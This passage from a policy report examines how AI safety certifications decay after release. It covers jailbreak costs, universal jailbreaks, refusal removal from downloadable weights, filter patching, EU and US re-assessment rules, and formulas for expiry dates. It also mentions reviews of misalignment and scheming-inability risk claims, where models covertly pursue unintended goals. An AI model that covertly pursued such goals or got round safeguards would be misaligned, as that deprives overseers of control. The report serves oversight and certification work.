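The dollar figures also depend heavily on assumptions about how the attacker works. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, the average cost for Grok in the cyber domain was $24. Timm and colleagues also estimate that an attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak would pay $206 if they try each candidate on eight requests and confirm the promising ones on about a hundred, or $954 if they skip the quick screening. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting they tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

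The figure of $14,000 needs even more care, because it comes from attacks that failed. If *n* random candidates all fail, the share *p* of working ones in the whole pool may still be above zero. The largest share that would produce a complete failure at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 failures, up to 0.3% of the pool might still work, so someone searching it at random should expect to try at least about 333 candidates. Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of that search. Their estimate is a lower limit only for someone who draws from the same pool in the same way, and another method could cost much less. They left out attacks that adapt to the target, which broke the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended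 systems. It would therefore be a mistake to write "costs at least $14,000 to break" into a certification of Fable 5.

AISI measures the effort an attack takes in expert time. It compared two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. Developers had added more layers of defence in the meantime, and AISI attributes differences in safeguard strength mainly to this kind of investment. A model's capability only weakly predicted its robustness.

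The 40-fold difference shows that defences improved from one release to the next. It does not directly measure how well one release's safeguards hold up over time. To measure that, AISI would have to attack the same model, with the same safeguards, on two dates, which none of the studies described here did.

The details of the comparison hint at what ageing could look like. The expert broke the first model in 10 minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness, but needed a new jailbreak for the second. If somebody published that jailbreak and the developer did nothing, the next attacker would not have to spend 7 hours inventing it, and might need only about 10 minutes to look it up and use it. The time needed to break an unpatched system may therefore stay the same for months and then drop within a day.

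### From hours of effort to expected harm

A certifier who knows that an attack takes 7 hours still needs to work out whether the risk is acceptable. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues link attack time to risk with an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm a protected AI assistant adds to the harm that would occur without it.

The first input is the evasion-cost curve, which plots the requests the red team got fulfilled against the hours it spent. A partly useful answer earns a partial score. The developer adds the time red-teamers would have lost to account bans rather than actually banning them, because real bans would make the results erratic. A second team measures that lost time separately by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer uses the combined curves to obtain *E*(*r*), the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

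The second input is the willingness-to-pay distribution, *f*(*t*), which describes how many would-be attackers are willing to put *t* hours into an attempt. Experts on the threat estimate this distribution, as well as the number *a* of attempts per year, the damage *D* from a successful attempt, and the chance *p*_none(*t*) of success after *t* hours without the AI assistant. Tests of the unprotected model help them estimate *p*_pre(*t*), the chance of success after *t* hours with the model's full help.

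The model then moves the last of these curves to the right, because time spent evading safeguards is time not spent on the weapon. If an attacker with full access would make *Q* requests per hour, then

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*),

where *p*_post is the chance of success against the protected model. Take an attacker with 100 hours to spend. If evading the safeguards takes 40 of them, the attacker is as likely to succeed as somebody who worked with the unprotected model for 60 hours. If evasion takes 4 hours, the equivalent is 96.

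The yearly risk with the protected model is the chance of success averaged over all attackers, multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage:

*R*_post = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*_post(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The same integral with *p*_none gives *R*_none, the risk without the assistant, and the uplift is *R*_post − *R*_none. A developer following the scheme releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a preset threshold.

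After release, the red team's searches keep changing *E*(*r*), and the developer recalculates the risk each time. These searches can last months and use jailbreaks bought on black markets. If the risk is forecast to cross the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, but tested it in a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers need time to finish their projects. A month would be too long where a few successful requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave that case unresolved.

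A faster attack can let many more people misuse a model. Suppose, as an invented example, that at certification getting past the safeguards takes a median of 40 hours, and that 1,000 people a year would misuse the model if it were easy. Only 2% of them would spend 40 hours, so 20 get through. A year later, somebody publishes a method that cuts the median to 4 hours, which 30% are willing to spend. Now 300 get through, 15 times as many. A test that allowed 40 hours and reported only whether the red team succeeded would have given the same result on both dates.

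The example simplifies by assuming that everyone needs the median time. Harm may not rise 15-fold, because many of the 280 newcomers will give up early in the project, while the original 20 each have 36 more hours to work on it. The result also depends on how the share of people willing to try changes with the hours required. If 4% rather than 30% would spend 4 hours, the same attack only doubles the number who get through. If the share instead follows a power law between 2% at 40 hours and 30% at 4 hours, its exponent is ln 15 / ln 10, or about 1.18, and the number has already doubled when the effort falls to about 22 hours.

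No test can measure these percentages directly. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe theirs as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be made conservative. For an ageing certification, the weakest assumption seems to be that the number of attempts per year is fixed, because a jailbreak that spreads on social media may well attract people who would otherwise never have tried. I would trust the model more to show whether the risk is rising or falling, and roughly how sensitive it is to a fall in the effort needed to get past the safeguards, than to estimate expected deaths.

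### Repairs that leave the weights alone

When a new attack lowers the cost of getting past the safeguards, the developer of a hosted model can often raise it again. Users reach a hosted model over the internet, and every request passes through computers that the developer controls. Besides filters and account bans, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues list identity checks, which make it harder to return after a ban, and a bounty that pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. Their imaginary developer adds newly found jailbreaks to its training data and updates its systems every 24 hours.

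Those updates cover the assistant as well as the filters. Retraining the assistant produces new weights that need a new certification, while retraining a filter doesn't change the certified weights.

Filters can improve a good deal on their own. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming but blocked too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a later public bounty turned up one universal jailbreak. The earlier filters increased compute by 23.7%, and their replacements increase it by about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack on the new system got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This result does not rule out an attack that got such answers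 to some of the eight.

A patch may protect less than it seems to. Timm and colleagues expect word-for-word copies of public attacks to work poorly, because companies patch them, but find that the underlying idea often still works in a new form. Nasr and colleagues got past filters even when several were combined, though they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A certifier should therefore have a new red team study and attack the patched system, and credit the patch only with the effort that this team reports. In the invented example, a patch that brings the median effort back to 40 hours restores the original level of protection. If the patch brings it only to 10 hours, it stops the published attack, but on the same power law about 100 people still get through instead of 20.

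### Why downloadable weights need an inability claim

None of these repairs works once people can download the weights. They can run the model on their own machines without the filters, and the developer has no accounts to ban. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone delete the old one. AISI adds that basic techniques cheaply remove a downloadable model's trained refusals, and that its experts broke such models much faster than well-defended hosted ones.

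In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much dangerous capability the safeguards of such models suppress. They multiplied a model's accuracy on questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge by the share of harmful requests it complied with. They call the difference in this product before and after removing the safeguards the safety gap. If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests, it scores 0.035. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, it scores 0.665, so the safety gap is 0.63. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which are now old, the gap widened as the models got larger.

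For a downloadable model, only the second score is relevant to what the public could do. The certifier has to assume that the safeguards take almost no effort to remove, so it can rely only on the inability claim, which brings all the problems of elicitation. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may help support that claim, and AISI reports early evidence that this can work while preserving harmless abilities. But Dombrowski and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can restore knowledge that a developer has tried to remove after training, so a certifier should test a fine-tuned copy before accepting that the knowledge is gone.

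An organisation that downloads a model and runs it behind its own filters can still make a safeguard claim about its own users, but the claim covers only that installation. Similarly, if somebody steals a hosted model's weights, the developer's filters still protect the official service but not the stolen copy.

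## Check what certification schemes, laws and company policies require after release

Smart cards and payment terminals can stay in use unchanged for years while researchers find new ways to attack them. Their makers faced this problem long before AI developers did, and the certification schemes for these products have a rule for re-testing them. In the European Union, AI developers can now sign up to a similar rule, although it leaves more to their own judgement. American laws deal more with a company's procedures than with the age of a model's test results.

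### The Common Criteria rule for an unchanged product

Under the Common Criteria, a manufacturer writes a "security target", which describes the threats the product should withstand and the security functions that counter them. An independent laboratory tests the product against that document. It also searches for ways to break the product, in a "vulnerability analysis" done at one of five levels of rigour. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), getting a certificate takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

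These certificates had no end date until 2019, when the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), which maintains the scheme's technical procedures, introduced one. CCDB's procedure *Certificate validity* (CCDB-012, 2021) justifies the change by acknowledging that "certificates can only be considered technically valid at their time of issuance", because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop or calculate how long a product will resist them.

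The certificate still gets an expiry date, by default five years after issue, but the date is administrative and governs only how long the product stays on the public list of certified products and when its certificate moves to the archive. CCDB chose five years to balance the needs of certification bodies and businesses, and can set a different period for particular kinds of product. The figure was not an estimate of how fast attacks improve, so an AI certifier who adopted it would be copying an administrative rule.

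Someone who buys a product in the third year of its certificate therefore has no assurance about attacks invented in the second year, even though the certificate is still valid. CCDB leaves that risk with users, who must decide whether the product still suits them. The remedy is a re-assessment, which tests the unchanged product against the latest attacks. If the product passes, its certificate runs for another five years.

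### How the EU scheme brings in new attacks

CCDB-012 left the details of re-assessment for later. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which sets up the EU's own scheme based on the Common Criteria, fills in many of them. It forbids manufacturers from certifying themselves and limits certificates to five years, unless a national authority approves a longer period.

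A manufacturer can ask for a review when its certificate has less than nine months left, or at any time if it wants the vulnerability assessment repeated against current attacks. The certification body can also start a review for "other justified reasons". The laboratory that did the previous evaluation does the re-assessment. It reuses every earlier result that still applies and concentrates on the parts that new threats could affect, especially the vulnerability analysis. The laboratory updates its technical report, the certification body reviews the update and writes a re-assessment report, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes the outcome.

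Re-testing at the same laboratory saves money and makes the old and new results easier to compare, but a team that overlooked a whole class of attack the first time may well overlook it again.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) clarified how a re-assessment can end, which the original regulation had left vague. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or replaces it with one that expires later. If the product fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope. It can also suspend a certificate while the manufacturer works on a remedy.

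When a product changes, the manufacturer describes the changes and their likely effects, and the certification body classes them as minor or major. A change is major if it may adversely affect the assurance that the certificate expresses, and it then requires a re-evaluation. Several minor changes can add up to a major one. The European Commission gives the repair of an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which may surprise AI developers who consider patching a filter routine maintenance. However, if the certificate covers a procedure for patches, the manufacturer can install a fix for a critical vulnerability during the re-evaluation.

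The scheme also specifies which attacks a laboratory has to consider. An annex to the regulation lists "state-of-the-art documents", including one on attacks against smart cards and another on attacks against hardware such as payment terminals, which help the laboratory judge how strong an attacker would have to be. A group of national authorities endorses the documents, and each has a version number. The 2025 amendment introduced version 2 of both attack documents, which applies to any re-assessment that starts on or after December 29, 2025, the day the amendment took effect. A re-assessment already under way could keep the old version. Laboratories that start work in the same month therefore use the same list, and anyone who reads the certificate later can look up which list that was.

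Under the EU rule, a new attack does not automatically start a re-assessment, because the certification body "may" review a certificate and the manufacturer "may" request a review. A manufacturer that learns of a possible vulnerability must analyse its impact, and must report it to the certification body if attackers could exploit it. If attackers get better in general but nobody identifies a flaw in the certified product, the only fixed deadline is the certificate's expiry date.

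### Vulnerabilities that came to light after certification

Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and wrote software to match the certified products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 active and 274 archived certificates. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, and the rest were already public.

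The 362 certificates do not give a failure rate, because the software could link only 684 certificates to any product record in the database, and a manual check found that 89% of its matches were right. The analysis also excludes smart cards, because that industry rarely reports its flaws to the database. Smart cards are the certified products that most resemble a frozen model, yet they have the least public evidence. The 59% is a share of disclosed vulnerabilities only, and the original evaluation's methods may have been able to find some of them.

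Products that had passed a higher level of vulnerability analysis tended to have less severe vulnerabilities (a rank correlation of −0.34 with severity scores), but hardly fewer of them (−0.08). These are correlations across very different kinds of product, so they do not prove that the extra testing prevented anything.

There is little evidence that new vulnerabilities lead to early withdrawal of certificates. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, only two of which were for products with a known vulnerability, and they conclude that manufacturers mostly give up certificates early for other reasons. They also read 25 official updates to certified products that had developed vulnerabilities. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. In several others, the flaw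 was said to lie outside the certified part of the product, but the reasons were given only in a document that the public cannot see.

The ROCA flaw let attackers recover private keys that certain Infineon chips had generated. Estonia's identity cards contained an affected chip with a certificate from 2013, but the government learned of the problem only in September 2017, shortly before an election in which people could vote with the cards. A warning sent to all EU members that June had named two other products. Following the links between certificates from those two leads to more than a hundred others, but not to Estonia's, which used a different chip with the same cryptographic software. AI certifiers have a similar problem when many products use the same weights. Anyone who finds that a model exceeds the capabilities stated in its certification needs a list of every other certification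 that relies on that model.

### What the EU's AI code requires for an unchanged model

Among the AI rules discussed here, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring re-assessment. Its safety and security chapter applies to "systemic-risk" models, which are roughly the most capable ones, and offers their developers a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance by other means, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since August 2, 2026.

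Before release, a developer that has signed gives the EU's AI Office a "Model Report". In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Several duties continue after release.

| Duty | When it applies | What it means for an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Update the Model Report after a full new risk assessment | When there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined | Applies |
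| Send the AI Office an updated report | Every six months, for the developer's most capable models on the market | Waived if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed |
| Run lighter tests | At trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies | Applies if the developer chose a trigger such as elapsed time |
| Monitor the model in use | Until the developer takes it off the market | Applies |
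| Assess the company's safety framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is cause | Covers procedures, not the model itself |

The first duty can apply even if the model has not changed. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists examples of sufficient grounds, including developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods" or that undermine the real-world validity of the earlier tests. A much better scaffold could do either. The list does not name new jailbreaks, but it is only illustrative. If a developer argued that a model was safe because its filters worked, a universal jailbreak that defeats those filters would undermine the argument.

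A developer that deliberately changes a model has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. When circumstances outside the model change, the developer only has to finish it "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. The Code doesn't specify a number of days, and the public can keep using the model in the meantime unless the developer decides that the risk has become unacceptable.

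The six-monthly update can easily fail to catch what a developer has missed if the model's weights are frozen. If a developer releases a model in January and a university publishes a scaffold in April that doubles the model's score on dangerous tasks, the developer could argue in July that the weights are the same, so the capabilities have not changed and it owes no update.

That reading is probably wrong. Elsewhere, the same measure counts access to additional tools and more computing at run time as ways a model's capabilities or affordances can change. The glossary also describes elicitation as a way to measure the full range of capabilities people can likely attain. Under this broader reading, the April scaffold removes the exemption. But a developer that has not noticed the scaffold, or has not tried it on this model, will sincerely believe that nothing has changed. It would need a re-test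 to find out, and the exemption lets it skip the re-test.

The six-monthly duty covers only a developer's most capable models on the market, so a certified model is usually no longer covered once its successors appear. The duty to react to new evidence remains, but nobody has to look for that evidence on a regular schedule.

If a full assessment does take place, the developer has to use state-of-the-art elicitation, at least match what the relevant misusers could get out of the model, and test the safeguards under attack. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The developer need not repeat the parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate, much as in the EU's Common Criteria scheme. A certifier should ask which old results the developer kept and why, because better elicitation makes old capability scores obsolete.

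The developer does the assessment itself. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer searched early and could not find qualified ones, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. These evaluators can then try new methods without waiting for the developer to announce a re-test.

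That exception makes one model's clearance depend on another's. A new model qualifies if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than the reference model on suitable light benchmarks. A model that went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because a new scaffold shows it is more dangerous than previously thought, the developer has six months to find another reference or treat the newer model as subject to all the normal duties. A certifier who accepts a model because it is similar to an older one should therefore record which older model was used and re-test that model as well.

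### American laws and the companies' own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. New attacks on an unmodified model do not trigger a new report. Whether SB 53 requires a re-test, and whether outsiders take part, therefore depends mostly on what the company promised in its framework.

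New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require published frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit is a regular opportunity to ask about an old model. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without running any new attacks, so a certifier should not treat the audit as a re-test unless the auditor tested the model.

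The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, is even less settled. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. It is too early to tell whether those standards will address unchanged models.

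Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for a new evaluation after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Under both rules, improved methods alone were enough reason to re-test, with elapsed time as a rough measure of the improvement. Both companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so a certifier should check the current text before relying on either interval.

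Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports that cover its models up to a stated date. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on models other than its two main subjects, Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. An older model can therefore be reviewed again just because a new report is due. This is useful, but a company can renew its argument about a model without re-testing it. The trigger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depends on changes that OpenAI makes, so a new scaffold built by someone outside the company would not set it off.

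METR has tried the periodic approach as an outside assessor. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) called repeated, company-wide assessments like this much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model on its release. They suit a company whose models change every few months, but a hospital or ministry that has bought one frozen model still needs somebody to re-test that model.

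### A dated judgement that rests on limited capability

In August 2026, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models acting against its intentions) was low as of July 15. Three METR researchers examined that judgement in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

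This affects how long the judgement can last. If the risk was low because the models could not do enough damage, the conclusion is close to an inability claim, and better elicitation can weaken it without any change to the weights. Anthropic's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anyone who relied on the "low" judgement a year later would be relying on tests that reviewers doubted from the start.

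Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they ran no tests of the models. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

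A second review followed in November, this time with extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that models speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date. Anthropic's own assessment, which covered the same models as of the same date, had placed them further from the threshold.

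*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that the models score too near the top for the tests to show how much more they can do. This is one reason for caution about that threshold. A claim that a model lacks a capability needs tests that the model fails. Once the model passes them, re-running them with a better scaffold adds nothing, and the certifier needs harder tests.

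The same commentary describes a safeguard judgement that Anthropic had to revise. The company had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers, and it raised its earlier risk rating for one category of chemical and biological weapons when the gap came to light. The revision did not require a new attack, so a re-test of a safeguard claim should begin by confirming that the certified safeguards are running on the live service, before anyone spends money on new jailbreaks.

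### Where the comparison with smart cards breaks down

AI testers have no agreed catalogue of the kinds of attack they must consider, like the one laboratories use when they re-assess smart cards. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires state-of-the-art methods, but it defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, and leaves each developer and evaluator to decide what that includes. Two competent teams could both comply in the same month using different scaffolds, token budgets and jailbreaks, and get different results on the same weights. If the second team found more danger, it would be hard to tell whether attacks had improved or that team had chosen better ones.

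AI studies have no common scale for attacker strength. Common Criteria laboratories rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires, then compare the total with the level the product is claimed to resist. Some AI studies report hours, others dollars, and others the number of attempts. The Code's glossary quantifies one kind of attacker, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. But that definition is for protecting a developer's systems against outsiders who might steal the weights, and the glossary has no similar profile for a person who tries to get dangerous help from a released model.

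A smart-card certificate is about resistance to attack, like a safeguard claim. Nobody has to establish how much harm the card could do if its owner found a cleverer way to use it, so the Common Criteria have no ready-made method for re-assessing an inability claim. To cover inability claims, an AI catalogue would also have to list elicitation methods, with the token budget and the amount of fine-tuning that a tester must try.

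Hosted AI services also have trouble meeting a requirement that certified products stay unchanged. Under the EU scheme, the products a manufacturer sells as certified must be strictly identical to the one the laboratory tested. A developer that updates its filters every day cannot meet that condition for the whole service, even if the weights never change. The certifier could treat the weights as the unchanged part and put the filters under an approved patch procedure, as the EU scheme allows for urgent repairs. The certification would then have to record the exact weights and the version of the filters on the day of the test. It would also have to record the attack methods the testers used, because no outside document yet does.

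## Set the safety margin, the expiry date and the events that force an earlier re-test

A certifier can base the expiry date on the model's own test results instead of using an administrative period, such as the Common Criteria's five years. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case stays valid, and why. The safety case under review argued that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer never intended. The reviewers also wanted it to specify which observed behaviour would invalidate it. A certification likewise needs a justified expiry date and a list of events that bring the re-test forward.

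### The margin and the date are one calculation

Suppose an inability claim says that a model cannot complete dangerous tasks that would take a skilled person more than a certain number of hours. Let *H\** be that limit and *H₀* the time horizon that testers measured at certification. Let *d* be the number of months in which new methods alone double the horizon of the same weights, and *L* the number of months a re-test takes. The re-test then has to start no later than

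*T* = *d* · log₂(*H\** / *H₀*) − *L*

months after certification. The logarithm counts the doublings left before the model reaches the limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is a horizon of 8 hours and the model's horizon is 2 hours, two doublings below it. The model reaches the limit after 24 months if new methods double its horizon every 12 months, or after 12 months if they double it every 6. A re-test that takes 3 months must therefore start by month 21 in the first case and month 9 in the second. If it hasn't started by then, the certification should expire, because the model will probably have reached the limit before the results arrive.

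The same formula gives the margin a buyer needs for a certification of a given length. If the next re-test is 24 months away, the model needs a margin of 2.25 doublings at the slower rate, so it may score at most about 1 hour 40 minutes at certification. At the faster rate, it may score at most 21 minutes. A five-year certification would require a score under 13 minutes at the slower rate and about 20 seconds at the faster one.

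The starting score *H₀* is often too low. Each doubling that the first testers missed shortens the certification by *d* months, and AISI's sixfold gain from a larger token budget is more than two and a half doublings. If the certifier in the example measured 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, and the same sixfold factor applied, the true figure would be 12 hours and the model would already be over the limit.

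Long tasks are also scarce. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its narrow cyber suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and that two recent models solve nearly all of them. A certifier with few tasks near the limit should use the upper end of the uncertainty range for *H₀*, because the best estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

Safeguard claims tend to fail suddenly instead, so the relevant rate is how often somebody finds a break. If breaks arrive at random, once every *m* months on average, the chance that at least one has appeared within *T* months is

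1 − e^(−*T*/*m*).

If safeguards last 12 months on average before someone breaks them (an invented figure), the chance that they have been broken is 22% after 3 months and 63% after 12. A certifier who can tolerate a 20% chance of relying on broken safeguards would have to re-test slightly more often than every 3 months.

### Why the rate has to come from frozen models

The best-known rate in this area comes from AISI, which estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the formula implies that the model in the example would reach the limit after 9.4 months, so the re-test would have to start after about 6 months.

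But AISI measured successive new models, and kept the token budget and the simple scaffold the same so that it could compare them. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from new weights, which a frozen model never gets. The figure probably overstates how fast a certification decays by a wide margin, because swapping one good scaffold for another has mostly produced small gains. It hasn't been stable even for new models. AISI's estimate in November 2025 was 8 months, and the two models it tested after February beat the 4.7-month trend.

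It would be the same mistake to assume that a frozen model gets cheaper to run as fast as AI in general does. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the cost of running AI at a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 a year. If the price of a frozen model's tokens fell that fast, the rough exponent of 0.6 from AISI's horizon figures would imply that its horizon at constant cost doubles every 6 to 13 months. But Scher uses the falling cost to argue that companies should replace their models often, and much of the saving comes from the replacements. A frozen model gets only the savings from cheaper hardware and more efficient serving.

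Almost nobody measures the rate a certifier needs. Scher says this is because companies keep a base model for a little under a year and a flagship version for only a few months, so it makes little sense to keep working on an old one. He thinks the last models that people fully elicited were probably the BERT family of language models, released in 2018, which thousands of researchers worked on for years.

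### The attempt to forecast gains from new methods

Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024), in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate the frozen-model rate to learn how dangerous a leaked or openly released model might become as people built on it. They collected methods from papers published between 2020 and 2023 and sorted them into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. For each method, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain on an imaginary "average task" and reduced the estimate where the method overlapped with earlier ones.

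They then combined the categories. With the category totals sorted from the largest, *C₀*, to the smallest, *C₄*, the overall gain is

*C₀* · *C₁*^*M* · *C₂*^(*M*²) · *C₃*^(*M*³) · *C₄*^(*M*⁴).

The constant *M*, between 0 and 1, sets how fully the gains from different categories of methods combine. At 1 they would multiply in full, and at 0 only the best category would count. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, partly by intuition, and found that the overall gain grew about tenfold a year. It would have grown about fourfold with *M* at 0.3 and about fortyfold with *M* at 0.8. *M* affects the total gain even more than the growth rate. Their category figures for late 2023 give an overall gain of roughly 1,200 with *M* at 0.3 and 2.4 million with *M* at 0.8.

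Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously and describe many of their inputs as quick guesses. Researchers tend to publish results on the tasks where their method does best, which inflates the gains. Some of the later methods also use far more computing at run time than the earlier ones, so the trend reflects both better methods and more computing. Lifland and colleagues expect the methods they missed to roughly cancel these biases, but this is also a guess. Returns will also diminish at some point, since no scaffold would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

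To use the result, a certifier would also have to guess how training compute affects a model's horizon, because the forecast is in units of training compute and the margin is in hours. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute doubled the horizon. The three growth rates would then give doubling times of 20, 12 and 7.5 months, and the example model would be due for a re-test after 37, 21 or 12 months.

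In 2023, Davidson and colleagues suggested tracking the rate of improvement over time, partly to help set safety buffers. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the obvious next step was to run old and new methods on the same base models and measure the scores directly. That would avoid the conversion from training compute and remove most of the guesses about how methods combine.

Some kinds of gain may be easier to forecast than others. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, think forecasts are most promising for gains from extra computing at run time, where researchers have begun to find regular scaling laws. Gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate. Gains from restricted assets, such as a government's classified data, are the hardest, because outsiders don't know their present level. Goemans and colleagues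 say it is currently difficult to rely on forecasting for safety.

### Whether an expiry date has any technical meaning

Sceptics conclude that no expiry date can be justified. Barnett and Thiergart say that safety buffers rest on "unjustifiable assumptions", because a new method could use up the buffer before the next scheduled test. Shah and colleagues cite a precedent for such jumps, in which Glazunov and Brand improved a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. Scher goes further and thinks nobody could disprove the claim that a strong team, given four years, could get today's best models to automate 95% of current AI research tasks.

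Clymer and colleagues asked for a large safety margin in 2024 because of the same uncertainty. Companies do use buffers, expressed in training compute or months, but they don't always explain them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25% for its explanation of how its capability assessments account for later enhancements, and asked for more detail on how the company had made sure its buffer was wide enough.

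The sceptics are right that an expiry date can't guarantee the model will stay under the limit until then. But a certification without a date implies that the model's capabilities will never reach the limit. If nobody can predict how fast those capabilities will rise, it makes sense to re-test more often.

An expiry date can also be useful without a forecast. If approval lapses by default on that date, it is clear who has to produce new evidence and when. Under DO-330, an aviation standard for qualifying software tools, an earlier approval lapses by default after a relevant change, and the applicant has to demonstrate that it still holds. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) proposes the same default for AI governance documents.

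The rough margin is useful only if it leads to the right decision even when the rate is wrong, which it does at the extremes. A model that scores 6 hours against the 8-hour limit has less than half a doubling left. Its re-test would be due after 2 months at the slower of the two invented rates, and at the faster one there isn't time to complete a re-test, so an inability certification makes no sense at either rate. A model that scores 15 minutes has five doublings left and could go at least 27 months without a re-test at either rate.

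Between the extremes, as with the model at 2 hours, the expiry date depends on the rate. The certifier should assume the faster rate there, because a late re-test leaves people relying on a false certification, which is worse than paying for an early one that wasn't needed. None of this protects against a sudden jump, so the certifier also needs triggers for an earlier re-test.

### Events that should bring the re-test forward

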